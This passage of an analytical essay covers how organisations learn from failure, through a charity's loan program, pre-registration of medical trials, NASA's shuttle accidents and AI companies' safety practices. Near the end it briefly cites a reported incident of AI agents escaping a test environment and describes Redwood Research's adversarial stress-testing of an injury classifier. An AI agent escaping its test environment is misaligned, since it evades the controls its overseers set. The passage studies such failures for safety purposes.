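The two reasons are unrelated as evidence. A suspected bribe for a government permit is not evidence about whether a loan persuades a farmhand to travel. The trial also didn't depend on the partner's word about who had migrated, since separate teams asked the households. In 2017, however, those teams picked the households in loan villages from the partner's own list, a weakness they corrected the next year.

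The caveat about subsidies is fair as a statement about the idea, which did well in two trials and had some effect in a third. Lending to families that depend on seasonal migration may also help in other ways. *Remittance Frictions and Seasonal Poverty* (Mobarak, Vernot and Kharel, 2026) found that loans before the harvest improved food security for such families, and 98% of borrowers repaid. But Evidence Action had set out to learn whether its program would work on a large scale, and in 2017 the program did not.

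### Would it have closed anyway?

According to GiveWell, the break with the partner "tipped the balance" and led Evidence Action to decide to close the program before the 2018 results were in. So nobody can know whether the charity would have kept its promise because of a failed trial alone. A skeptic could say that closing the program was easy because by June 2019 it had lost both its recommendation and the organization that delivered it, and that the charity was then praised for its honesty. They could add that Evidence Action first responded to the null result as many organizations do, by blaming the delivery and trying again.

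Evidence Action did try again, under stricter terms than most. It stopped asking for money, said publicly that the program had not worked, and paid for a new trial of the changed version. The results suggest that the program would have struggled in any case. GiveWell's lowered forecast implied that migration would rise by about 16 percentage points, but the 2018 loans raised it by 12 points in the two original districts and not at all elsewhere. Evidence Action might have kept a smaller program in those two districts, but it would have had a hard time justifying the expansion.

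Other circumstances made closure easier. Evidence Action had much larger programs to turn to. Kanika Bahl, its chief executive, told Apolitical's *Scaling* that these reached more than 280 million people. She asked whether No Lean Season was "the best use of organisational time and attention." No Lean Season spent $3.1 million in 2017, and the partner employed most of the people working on it, including 102 field organizers (GiveWell, 2018). In late 2017 Evidence Action had two full-time staff on the program in Bangladesh. A charity with a single program would have had to lay off its own people and might have had to shut down.

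The trial was also hard to dismiss. Mobarak had proposed the program and helped run the evaluation, so the program's supporters could not blame the result on a hostile researcher. GiveWell gave this trial more weight than the earlier ones because it was close in scale to the program donors would be funding.

### What candor cost and earned

No Lean Season lost support after a credible null result, as Pritchett's model would predict, but GiveWell, the funder that withdrew its support, thought better of the charity. "It makes us trust them more," Catherine Hollander of GiveWell told NPR. GiveWell had reason to be annoyed, because it had been promoting the program to donors, but it needs accurate results to do its job. A donor who cares mainly about a moving story might have reacted differently.

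GiveWell planned to move the money left over from No Lean Season to Deworm the World, another Evidence Action program. It would then recommend that Good Ventures, the foundation that had given much of that money, cut its next grant to Deworm the World by the same amount. Evidence Action would lose the money but keep Good Ventures as a funder. According to its *Lookback*, GiveWell recommended a grant of about $65 million in January 2022 for the charity's chlorine dispensers, which let villagers treat their drinking water. The dispensers had their own evidence behind them, so nobody can say how much the charity's candor contributed, but the closure did not shut it out of large grants.

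The views of ordinary donors are harder to judge. The Charity Commission for England and Wales had a survey done in 2025 on what makes people trust a charity. *Before funding the next aid project, ask what became of the last* (Hughes, 2026) reports the main finding, which is that people care most that the money gets where it was meant to go and does some good. This suggests why a charity might hesitate to announce that a program made no difference.

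Evidence Action now keeps a public page about programs it has left. The charity stopped Winning Start, a reading program in Kenya, because it ran short of resources. It dropped a plan to teach Kenyan mothers about nutrition after contamination made the evaluation uninformative. In Botswana, an effort to warn schoolgirls about the HIV risk of relationships with older men showed no clear benefit. The fourth entry is No Lean Season. Readers of the page can tell whether a program ended for lack of money or lack of effect.

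The page is less useful as a record of failures. Its entries do not state what result would have counted as success. The No Lean Season entry says the 2017 trial showed "limited impact," although the trial detected none, and it leaves out the results of the 2018 trial. Still, the page kept the failures visible when the charity reorganized. In 2019, Evidence Action replaced its Beta incubator, which had run No Lean Season, with an "Accelerator," and told supporters about both the replacement and No Lean Season's closure in the same newsletter.

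The page does not mention Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers, which the charity has since cut back heavily. Apolitical's account of the No Lean Season closure had cited them as one of the charity's successes. In 2025 the charity decided to phase out about 56% of its dispensers in Kenya, after outside data showed that fewer people used them than it had believed. It then helped arrange an independent evaluation in Uganda and Malawi, which found the same problem. In 2026, Evidence Action announced in *Following the evidence even when it's hard* that it would leave Malawi and shrink the Uganda program to 55% of its reach over 24 months. As with the loans, the charity's own monitoring had made a program look better than it was, but this time the charity took years longer to find out.

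GiveWell again thanked the charity for its openness but no longer relies on openness alone. Every grant in its recent safe water portfolio includes outside surveys.

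## Heart-disease trials before and after success had to be defined in advance

The evaluators of No Lean Season put six primary outcomes on a public registry, which took away most of their freedom to pick a more flattering measure later. American medical researchers were required to do something similar starting around 2000. The share of large heart-disease trials that found the treatment worked fell from more than half before 2000 to less than one in ten afterward. The new rule probably explains part of the drop, but medicine changed in other ways in the same years.

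### The two sets of trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined trials funded between 1970 and 2012 by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Kaplan and Irvin included only randomized trials that tested a drug or dietary supplement on adults, had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year, and had a cardiovascular risk factor, an event such as a heart attack, or death as their primary outcome. They chose large trials because researchers nearly always publish them, so unpublished failures were unlikely to distort the count.

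For each trial, they recalculated the relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome among treated patients divided by the risk in the comparison group. A value of 1.0 means no difference. They counted a trial as a success only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 1.0.

| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
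| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| All trials | 30 | 25 |

If the success rate had not really changed, a gap this large would turn up by chance about once in 2,000 times.

A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry in which researchers state their primary and secondary outcomes. None of the 30 earlier teams registered before publishing, and all 25 later teams did. Kaplan and Irvin think the earlier researchers could measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the main result. They point out that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those teams had been free to present that measure as their main result, about half of the later trials would have looked like successes, close to the earlier rate.

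### How free choice produces successes

Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten independent outcomes. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of no false positives in all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The researchers therefore have about a 40% chance of at least one "success" from a useless drug. With 20 outcomes, the chance is about 64%. If they choose a single outcome beforehand, the chance is 5%.

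These figures are a little too high for a real heart trial. Outcomes overlap, since a patient who avoids a heart attack is also less likely to die, so there are fewer separate chances of a fluke. Some flukes also suggest harm rather than benefit. If only false benefits count, the chance of at least one among ten independent outcomes is about 22%. By the same calculation, researchers testing only useless drugs would need about 33 independent outcomes per trial to reach the early trials' 57% success rate. So free choice of outcomes is unlikely to explain all the early successes, and some of the drugs surely worked. Three of the early successes had death from any cause as their primary outcome, which leaves little room for interpretation.

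Besides choosing among measures, researchers can choose when to take the measurement or, as Kaplan and Irvin note, add several outcomes together in whatever combination favors the treatment.

### What else changed around 2000

Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Registration also came late, since 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, and 12 of those began before the 1997 law existed. These teams had to declare an outcome before they published, but they could not have registered it before they started, as strict pre-registration requires.

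Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations and found several of them weak. Of the later trials, 64% tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones, so the comparisons had not become tougher. Drug companies helped pay for 23 of the 25 later trials or supplied the medicines, which should have made favorable results more likely. Nearly all the treatments had done well enough in earlier studies to win government approval, so the researchers had not run out of promising drugs.

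Kaplan and Irvin write that their study does not allow a causal conclusion. They could not rule out better standard care as an explanation for the change in results. When patients already receive effective medicines, a new one has fewer heart attacks left to prevent. NHLBI had also become more closely involved in designing and running its trials.

Harder targets may also explain why fewer of the later trials succeeded. In roughly 16 of the 30 early trials, the primary outcome was an indirect sign of health, such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery. Only about four of the later trials used such a measure, and most of the others counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. Indirect signs can mislead, as they did in SANDS, one of the two later successes. It found a benefit in the thickness of an artery wall, but the treated patients had no fewer heart attacks or deaths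 and had significantly more adverse events.

Still, the move to harder targets explains little of the fall in the success rate. Among trials that counted deaths and other clinical events, 7 of 14 succeeded in the early period and 1 of 21 in the later one. If each kind of trial had kept its early success rate, the move would have lowered the overall rate only from 57% to about 52%.

Comparing trials published in the same month avoids the problem of changes over time. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 randomized trials from all fields of medicine, published in December 2012. Of the registered trials, 52.1% reported a positive result, compared with 60.9% of the unregistered ones. After adjusting for sample size, funding and other differences, the study found that registered trials were 13% less likely to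 be positive.

That gap is far smaller than the one in the heart trials, and it was about the same whether researchers registered on time or after the trial had started. Late registration restrains researchers less, so part of the gap may come from differences between teams that register and teams that don't. But these were mostly small trials, and only 37% of the registered ones were registered on time. The study therefore covers registration when many researchers treat it as a formality, and registration may have a larger effect when a funder such as NHLBI insists on it.

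### Outcome switching

Stating an outcome in advance restrains researchers only if someone later checks the published paper against it. Outcome switching is reporting different outcomes from the planned ones without telling the reader. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) looked for it in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials, listed all five journals as endorsing it. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes if they say so and explain why, so the COMPare team counted declared changes as correct.

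Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying they were new. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published | Response |
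|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 20 | 0 | Editors wrote that any interested reader could compare the documents |
| JAMA | 13 | 11 | 0 | Editors wrote that errors in a registry were more a matter for the people overseeing it |
| The Lancet | 24 | 20 | 16 | Published after 150 days on average; editors gave no view of their own |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 | 5 | Published online; editors warned readers against relying on COMPare's assessments |
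| BMJ | 3 | 2 | 2 | Published online; editors formally corrected one trial |

The New England Journal and JAMA also said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although their papers had added an average of 2.9 and 4.1 undeclared new outcomes, respectively. The New England Journal suggested that readers could check for themselves, but that is a lot of work, since the COMPare team took between one and seven hours to check each trial.

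In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analyzed the replies of 20 teams whose trials they had criticized. Some teams replied that they had not meant to manipulate anything, or that the discrepancies did not affect the main result. Both claims may often be true. COMPare counted discrepancies but did not measure how far they distorted the findings, and the New England Journal's papers reported 96% of primary outcomes correctly. But readers cannot tell a harmless switch from a convenient one unless the researchers disclose it. An earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, covered eight studies of how switching affected results. In half of the trials, the switch favored statistically significant findings.

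The problem has continued since COMPare. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, a 2024 study of trials in journals on digestive and liver disease, found a major discrepancy in the primary outcome of 76 of 285 registered trials (27%). The most common was a change in when the researchers measured the outcome. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that 124 of 466 publications reported primary outcomes that did not match the registered ones at all, and that only four publications gave specific reasons for a mismatch.

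### Registered reports

Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement, the registered report. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. Researchers then have less reason to hunt for a positive result, and editors cannot reject a negative one as uninteresting.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

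The gap is too wide to be explained by chance, but researchers chose their format. Those who doubt an effect may prefer registered reports because a journal might otherwise reject their null result. The format also combines a fixed plan, early criticism from reviewers and a promise to publish, so the comparison cannot show which matters most.

Filing a plan in advance may do less on its own than its supporters hoped. Researchers matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 ordinary studies on similar topics. The two groups had positive results at nearly the same rate, 69% and 68%, though the pre-registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. These percentages cover many minor hypotheses as well as the main ones, so they are not directly comparable with the 96% and 44%. Still, they suggest that much of the gap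 between those earlier figures comes from the journal's promise to publish. An organization that files a plan but waits to see the result before deciding whether to release it makes no such promise.

### Objections to pre-registration

Defenders of pre-registration say researchers may run any analysis they like as long as they label the unplanned ones exploratory. Some psychologists argue that pre-registration discourages exploration, because it makes unpredicted findings look second-rate. The history of niacin, a vitamin that lowers cholesterol, shows why the label is useful. In the Coronary Drug Project, which reported its main results in 1975, niacin did not reduce deaths during the planned follow-up period. A later, unplanned follow-up did find fewer deaths. This was a good reason to run another trial, but weak evidence that niacin saved lives. In 2011 a trial called AIM-HIGH, which gave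 niacin to patients already taking statins, found no benefit. The earlier finding could still have been right for patients of the 1970s, who had no statins.

The critics are right that exploratory work gets less credit. The psychology and neuroscience journal Cortex created a format for it in 2017 and by early 2024 had published only 17 such papers, compared with about 179 ordinary research articles a year. But leaving exploratory work unlabeled is worse, because readers mistake a lucky find for a successful prediction.

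A second objection is that researchers may choose a bad measure and then be stuck with it. The editors of Annals told the COMPare team that pre-specified outcomes can be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship." They were right that the outcomes can be wrong, but the guideline already lets researchers amend a plan if they give a reason. The COMPare team amended its own plan, adding two outcomes at the end of its study, and disclosed in its paper that they were not in the original protocol.

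The timing of an amendment matters more than the number of amendments. Researchers who published a trial in The Lancet defended their outcomes by saying they had listed them before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. If so, the results could not have guided the choice, and the change did little damage to the test. Goldacre and colleagues objected that the paper should still have told readers about the change. A dated amendment would have satisfied both sides. A change made after researchers have seen the results may also be an improvement, but they then need new data to test the new measure fairly.

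The most serious objection is that people file plans and then ignore them, as COMPare found. Some plans are also too vague for anyone to tell whether they were followed. The 2024 study of digestive and liver disease excluded 27 of its 312 registered trials because their primary outcomes were too imprecise to compare. A vague plan may be worse than none, since it makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

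The remedy is for someone independent to compare the plan with the paper before publication. Journal editors could do this faster than the COMPare team did, because they can ask the authors to explain an apparent mismatch. *RegCheck* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to do part of the comparison, which reviewers seem to avoid because it is laborious. Under the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current edition of the guideline, authors should report the registration date and where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan. This makes checking easier, but all five journals were listed as endorsers of the guideline in 2015 and still let the discrepancies through. Someone who can hold up publication needs to be responsible for the check, and the same is true of pre-registered tests in AI safety.

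## NASA's two shuttle accidents and how long organizations remember a failure

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA set up an office to check the safety of its programs but gave it no authority over the people whose work it checked. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and investigators found that the practices behind the first accident had returned. NASA had forgotten the lesson even though nobody had hidden or renamed the first failure and a presidential commission had published a detailed account of it within five months.

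### What NASA knew before Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings. On the cold morning of January 28, 1986, gas burned past a ring in the right booster, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

Engineers had seen damaged rings for years. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found trouble with the rings in these joints on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last. Nobody at NASA had analyzed the trend. Wiley Bunn, who ran quality assurance at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, admitted that once someone assembled the figures, "the data just jumps off the page at you."

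One warning came from a flight in April 1985, when the main ring in the booster's nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches. A review before the flight had predicted at most 0.070 inches. Officials put a launch constraint on the next six flights, meaning the problem was serious enough to justify not launching, but nobody notified managers outside Marshall, and the flights went ahead.

The remedy may have done harm. Technicians tested each joint before launch by pumping gas into it, and NASA had raised the test pressure to make sure the rings were in place. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from the flame, and the commission thought the holes were a likely cause of the damage to the rings. Yet officials told Jesse Moore, who ran NASA's space flight programs, that the higher pressure was the solution. Comparing flights before and after the change would have given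 them reason to doubt that claim.

NASA's safety staff at Marshall reported to the director who oversaw hardware development, and nobody invited them to the teleconference the night before the Challenger launch. In that call, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in the cold. Managers asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe.

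Calling the shuttle "operational" had also weakened NASA's safety checks. NASA adopted the label in 1982, after four test flights, as if the shuttle were an airliner. The next year it stopped requiring its centers to report most safety problems and trends to the shuttle program's managers. The official who proposed the cut later said that the old rules were not productive for the operational phase. This change suggests that the label misled people in the program, though Richard Truly, who took over space flight after the accident, said he didn't think it had "fooled anybody within the program."

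### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the launch decision and concluded that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She called the process the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat an abnormal result as normal. The first damaged ring violated the design rules. Engineers studied it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. When the crew came home safely, the engineers took the flight as support for their judgment, and the next damaged ring looked familiar. Each decision was reasonable given the one before, but together they took NASA far from its original rule.

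NASA's layers of management contributed to this by keeping information from spreading, as with the launch constraint that only Marshall knew about. Vaughan's term for this effect, given in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006), is "structural secrecy." The shuttle's still being an experimental vehicle also contributed. In *System Effects*, Vaughan notes that many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so one more anomaly did not seem like a sign of danger.

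In fairness to the managers, investigators who know which part failed can easily pick out its history, while managers before the accident had to find it among many other problems. That difficulty is a reason for managers to decide beforehand how much damage would stop the flights, because such a limit does not depend on anyone noticing that their standards have slipped.

### Why the new safety office did not prevent a second accident

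NASA took 32 months to redesign the joint and return to flight, and the O-rings did not cause another accident. It also created an Office of Safety, Reliability and Quality Assurance at its headquarters, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. But the commission wanted the office to have "direct authority" over safety throughout the agency, and according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA withheld it. Each space flight center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director. The shuttle program also funded the safety staff, so they depended on the managers they were checking.

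During the 1990s the shuttle program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power. NASA cut the workforce and handed some safety oversight to contractors, while planning launches as if the shuttle would be ready on almost any date. In September 2001 a senior official, William Readdy, testified that NASA had reduced the shuttle's risk "by more than a factor of five."

By then NASA had accepted another kind of damage. Foam insulation was not supposed to come off the shuttle's fuel tank, but Spaceflight Now reported that debris damaged dozens of heat-shield tiles on virtually every flight. In 2002 a piece of foam from the tank hit one of Atlantis's boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to follow up on the strike. In January 2003 foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and on February 1 the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven people aboard.

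The board found that NASA had tolerated the foam "without sufficient engineering justification" and that the safety staff had again been silent. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both investigations, heard "echoes of Challenger." Steven Wallace, another board member, told reporters, "It didn't get fixed last time," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*.

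The new office is a clear case of implementation failure, because the Rogers Commission had specified the powers it needed and NASA had not granted them. The accident therefore doesn't show whether an independent safety office would work. Safety staff with full authority might also have grown used to the foam.

The board thought many investigations stop too early. They find the broken part and the person who made the mistake, fix the part, replace or retrain the person, and treat the problem as solved. In Argyris's terms, this is single-loop learning. NASA fixed the booster joint well but kept the habits that had let it fly with a faulty one. Blaming individuals may also distract from other causes. *Driven to Distraction*, a study of how organizations respond to human error, argues that failures blamed on people take up much of an organization's limited attention.

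### Do organizations learn from failure?

NASA's flight record alone is not enough to show whether it became safer after Challenger. The shuttle flew 24 times before that accident and 87 times between it and the loss of Columbia. If the risk had been 2 in 113 on every flight, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been about one in five. Readdy therefore could not have relied on those flights as proof that NASA had become safer, and researchers who want to measure learning need to pool data from many organizations.

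In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied whether organizations that launch satellites and spacecraft into orbit learn from past launches. They chose the industry partly because launch failures are common and hard to hide. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. For each launch, they estimated the chance of failure from the organization's earlier successes and failures. Organizations with more past failures were less likely to fail on the next launch, while past successes made little difference.

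According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organizations kept an estimated 89 percent of what they had learned from failures after a year, and 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If knowledge keeps fading at the same yearly rate, a little over half of a lesson from failure is left after five years, and about 14 percent after 17 years, the time between Challenger and Columbia. The yearly rate is an average for the industry, and nobody measured what NASA itself remembered.

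In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai explains that failure might teach more because it makes an organization search for solutions and puts its executives in a more open frame of mind. He compared the Atlantis and Columbia flights. NASA counted the Atlantis flight as a success and learned little from the loose foam, then counted the Columbia flight as a failure and received 29 recommendations. Desai advises studying small failures and near misses, though he doesn't advise seeking out failures.

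*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) examines how organizations forget what they learned from a failure. It develops a theory from the two shuttle accidents and tests it on 146 drug companies. Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of these companies had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug or add a prominent warning to its label. Afterward they applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles about new clinical trials, but this caution declined over time. According to the university's account, *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), the causes of forgetting include staff turnover, a long period without errors, reorganization, pressure from investors and new executives.

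The study measured where companies put their effort, not how safe their drugs were. A company that has just withdrawn a drug may run more trials because regulators require them, and may stop once it has answered their questions. That would look the same in the data as forgetting. Polidoro's conclusion that firms swing between safety and other goals is therefore better supported than the idea that they become less safe each time they swing back.

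### How a statistical method can create learning that did not happen

The launch study has a more serious problem with its method. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, noticed that researchers who watch organizations up close rarely see them learn from failure, while researchers who analyze large data sets usually find strong learning. They suspected that the second result came from the method, which predicts the next result from the number of past successes and the number of past failures together. They list the launch study among the papers that use this method.

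A test of the method used 1,000 random results, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier results. Although these data contained no learning, the method found a statistically significant effect, with each past failure appearing to cut the chance of another by about 3 percentage points. Across 1,000 such random data sets, the method reported a false effect at least half the time, while a sound test would do so about 5 percent of the time.

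Two flaws produce the false effect.

1. Sort the results by the number of earlier failures. Every group except the last must be a run of successes that ends in one failure, because a failure is what starts the next group. Within each group, the failure comes when the count of successes is at its highest, so successes seem to lead to failure. Right after a failure, a new run of successes begins, so failures seem to lead to success.
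2. Running totals drift and never settle around an average. The usual threshold for statistical significance assumes that they do settle, so it lets through far too many chance findings.

Bennett and Snyder then applied the method to American liver transplants, counting a death within a day of surgery as a failure. Hospitals seemed to learn from such deaths, but the method found an effect about twice as large when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones.

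They suggested a simpler test of whether a recent failure makes the next operation safer. Using data on more than 111,000 transplants, they found no sign that it did. After a patient died within a day, the risk that the next patient at the same hospital would die that soon was about 0.7 percentage points above the usual 1.1 percent. Sicker patients or tired staff at the time may explain the increase. The test looks only at the last few operations, so it would miss improvement at a hospital that spent a year changing its procedures. The records also did not identify the surgeon.

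Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyze the rocket launches, and they say that some studies may have used controls that reduce the problem. The launch finding is therefore doubtful but not refuted, as are the 89 and 34 percent figures, which came from an extension of the same model. The award committee of Strategy Science (2026), the journal that published the critique, named it the year's best paper and said that the flaw had shaped "an entire literature's conclusions."

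*Take Your Time?* (Desai and Madsen, 2022) extends the launch data to 2017 and finds that organizations generally learn more by launching often, but do better with a slower pace after a recent failure. Someone should check this result for the same flaw before relying on it. If it holds, it matters to companies that release a new AI model every few months, since they have little time to work out why a safeguard failed before they build the next model.

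### Why people tune out their own failures

Organizations learn through their members, and experiments suggest that people learn poorly from their own failures. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies with 1,674 participants, who answered questions with two possible answers and were told whether they were right. Either result revealed the correct answer, yet on a later test people remembered less from the questions they had got wrong. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach explain that failure threatens people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. People learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, which is a good argument for publishing failures.

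Part of the effect may come from the scoring. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out that people who learn nothing from the feedback may repeat their first answer. That answer counts as correct if they were right the first time and as wrong if they were not, so a gap appears even if both groups learned equally little. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) found that the effect shrank when the feedback stated the correct answer. The lesson for a safety team is to write down what a failed test implies, so colleagues don't have to work it out from a bad score.

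Teams can do this in a debrief, a meeting where the people involved discuss what happened and what to change. Postmortems often start with one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled earlier studies and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. An average team with a debrief would outperform about 75 percent of teams without one, which is probably the source of the often-quoted claim that debriefs improve performance by 25 percent. Keiser and Arthur (2021) pooled 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

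These effects are more than ten times the 0.06 that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis found for school programs in large trials. They may be too high, as earlier estimates in education were, because the studies were small. The debrief studies averaged about 70 teams or individuals. Many also took place in training, where people do a task, discuss it and soon do a similar one again. Keiser and Arthur found that debriefs worked better with an objective record of performance, such as a recording. A team reviewing a failed safety method six months later may have no such record and no second attempt. But a debrief takes an hour or two, so even a much smaller effect would justify it.

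*Learning From Software Failures* (2025) cites studies going back to 2001 in which software organizations valued postmortems but rarely held them consistently.

### Speaking up, and telling useful failures from avoidable ones

Debriefs depend on people being willing to say what went wrong. Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that members can admit mistakes and raise concerns without being punished or humiliated. Executives she asked usually said that 2 to 5 percent of the failures in their organizations deserved blame, but that 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy. She concluded that many failures go unreported. This was an informal poll of executives' impressions, so the exact numbers mean little, but the gap is large.

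The night before Challenger launched, Thiokol engineers raised their objections with the right people, and managers overruled them. Psychological safety would therefore not have been enough to save the shuttle. An organization also needs someone who must answer such objections and has the authority to act on them.

Edmondson distinguishes three kinds of failure. People can prevent some by following a known procedure. Others arise in complex systems when several small problems combine. She calls a failure "intelligent" when it comes from a careful test of a question nobody could answer in advance and is no larger than necessary. A University of Illinois study fits this view. It found that companies learn more from failures caused by gaps in their knowledge than from slip-ups (Gies College of Business, 2024).

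The same problem can be a discovery at first and a repeated failure later. When the first O-ring came back damaged, NASA learned something about a new design. By the tenth or fifteenth, it was repeating a failure it already knew about. When a safety method fails, a team should therefore check whether someone had already tried the same thing, which requires a record of past failures.

### Applying the lessons to AI companies

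Two papers published in 2026 argue that AI developers are repeating these mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on disasters such as Challenger to criticize AI developers for improving and testing components separately, when accidents often come from how people and parts interact. AUC is a common score for how well a model sorts cases. The paper gives one AI example that researchers have measured, a model that used patients' past medical costs to judge how sick they were. The model underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system spent less on them. This example shows that a poorly chosen measure can do harm, but not that AI developers forget their failures.

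*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI. It identifies four pressures behind Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argues that all four exist at leading AI companies.

| Pressure | Example from the shuttle | Claim about AI companies | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and deadlines | Managers asked engineers to prove the launch was unsafe | People who urge caution must win the argument against speed | Earlier writing on AI races |
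| Confidence from past success | Shuttles came home safely with damaged rings | Companies treat each release without a disaster as proof of safety | Models that pass benchmarks and still behave badly in ways the benchmarks miss |
| Information that does not travel | Only Marshall knew about the launch constraint | Safety researchers' concerns do not reach the people who decide | Public statements by researchers who resigned |
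| Weak independent oversight | Safety staff reported to the hardware's developers | Companies write and enforce their own safety policies | The published policies |

The last claim has the strongest support, because anyone can read the policies. The others rest on analogy and on accounts from people who left. Barkett and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped a test environment, but one escape is not enough to show that a company had grown used to warning signs.

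The choice of cases is also a weakness. All three ended in disaster, so they cannot show how many organizations faced the same pressures and avoided one. Barkett and colleagues accept that the cases show how the process works and "not how often" it ends in failure. They also acknowledge that resignations and rewritten safety policies could be signs of companies learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof."

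They propose using successive versions of companies' safety frameworks to test whether companies are learning or drifting. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety evidence and capability thresholds should become clearer or stricter, whereas if they are drifting, changes should follow competitors' moves and the wording should become more permissive. Nobody has run this test yet, and it would be hard to do well because a company tends to gather safety evidence about a model just as it prepares to release it, when competition is also most intense. A looser threshold can also be an honest correction, so the people judging each change would need the company's stated reasons as well as the dates. They should not know which competitor had just released a model.

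## Research teams that reported their own methods falling short

Barkett and colleagues had to judge AI companies from the outside, using published policies and former employees' accounts. Research groups can supply better evidence by testing their own methods and publishing bad results. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did this in 2022 with a filter meant to catch every injury in a story. A Google DeepMind team reported a bad result in March 2025 for a popular tool for reading the internal activity of language models. Both teams said their method had fallen short, but neither could say whether the idea was wrong or they had carried it out badly.

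### Redwood's injury filter

In August 2021, Redwood Research began a project to stop a language model from ever describing an injury. The researchers trained the model on fan fiction. Given three sentences of a story, the system had to write a fourth in which nobody got hurt. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that a sentence described an injury, and the system kept generating sentences until one scored low enough.

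The story task stood in for a harder problem. A powerful AI system might one day be able to do something catastrophic, and a good average record would not make up for doing so once. People cannot check every output of such a system by hand, so they would need an automatic check that almost never misses.

Redwood used three rounds of adversarial training. In each round, people looked for inputs that the model got wrong, labeled them correctly, added them to the training data and trained the model again.

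1. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. This round added 1,492 labeled passages.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, which added 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904.

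The project had two goals, and only one had a numerical target. The filter was not supposed to make the stories worse, so human judges comparing a filtered and an unfiltered sentence should prefer the filtered one about half the time. The system was also supposed to "never" describe an injury. In its project description, Redwood was unsure how many nines of reliability this meant (99.9% is three nines) and suggested "enough nines that we had to do something novel and interesting to get there." That standard measures the researchers' ingenuity, so a filter could meet it and still be unsafe. The team also did not count a miss if the story model itself had failed to understand that somebody was hurt, though it had not decided how to tell whether the model understood.

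### An upbeat report and its correction

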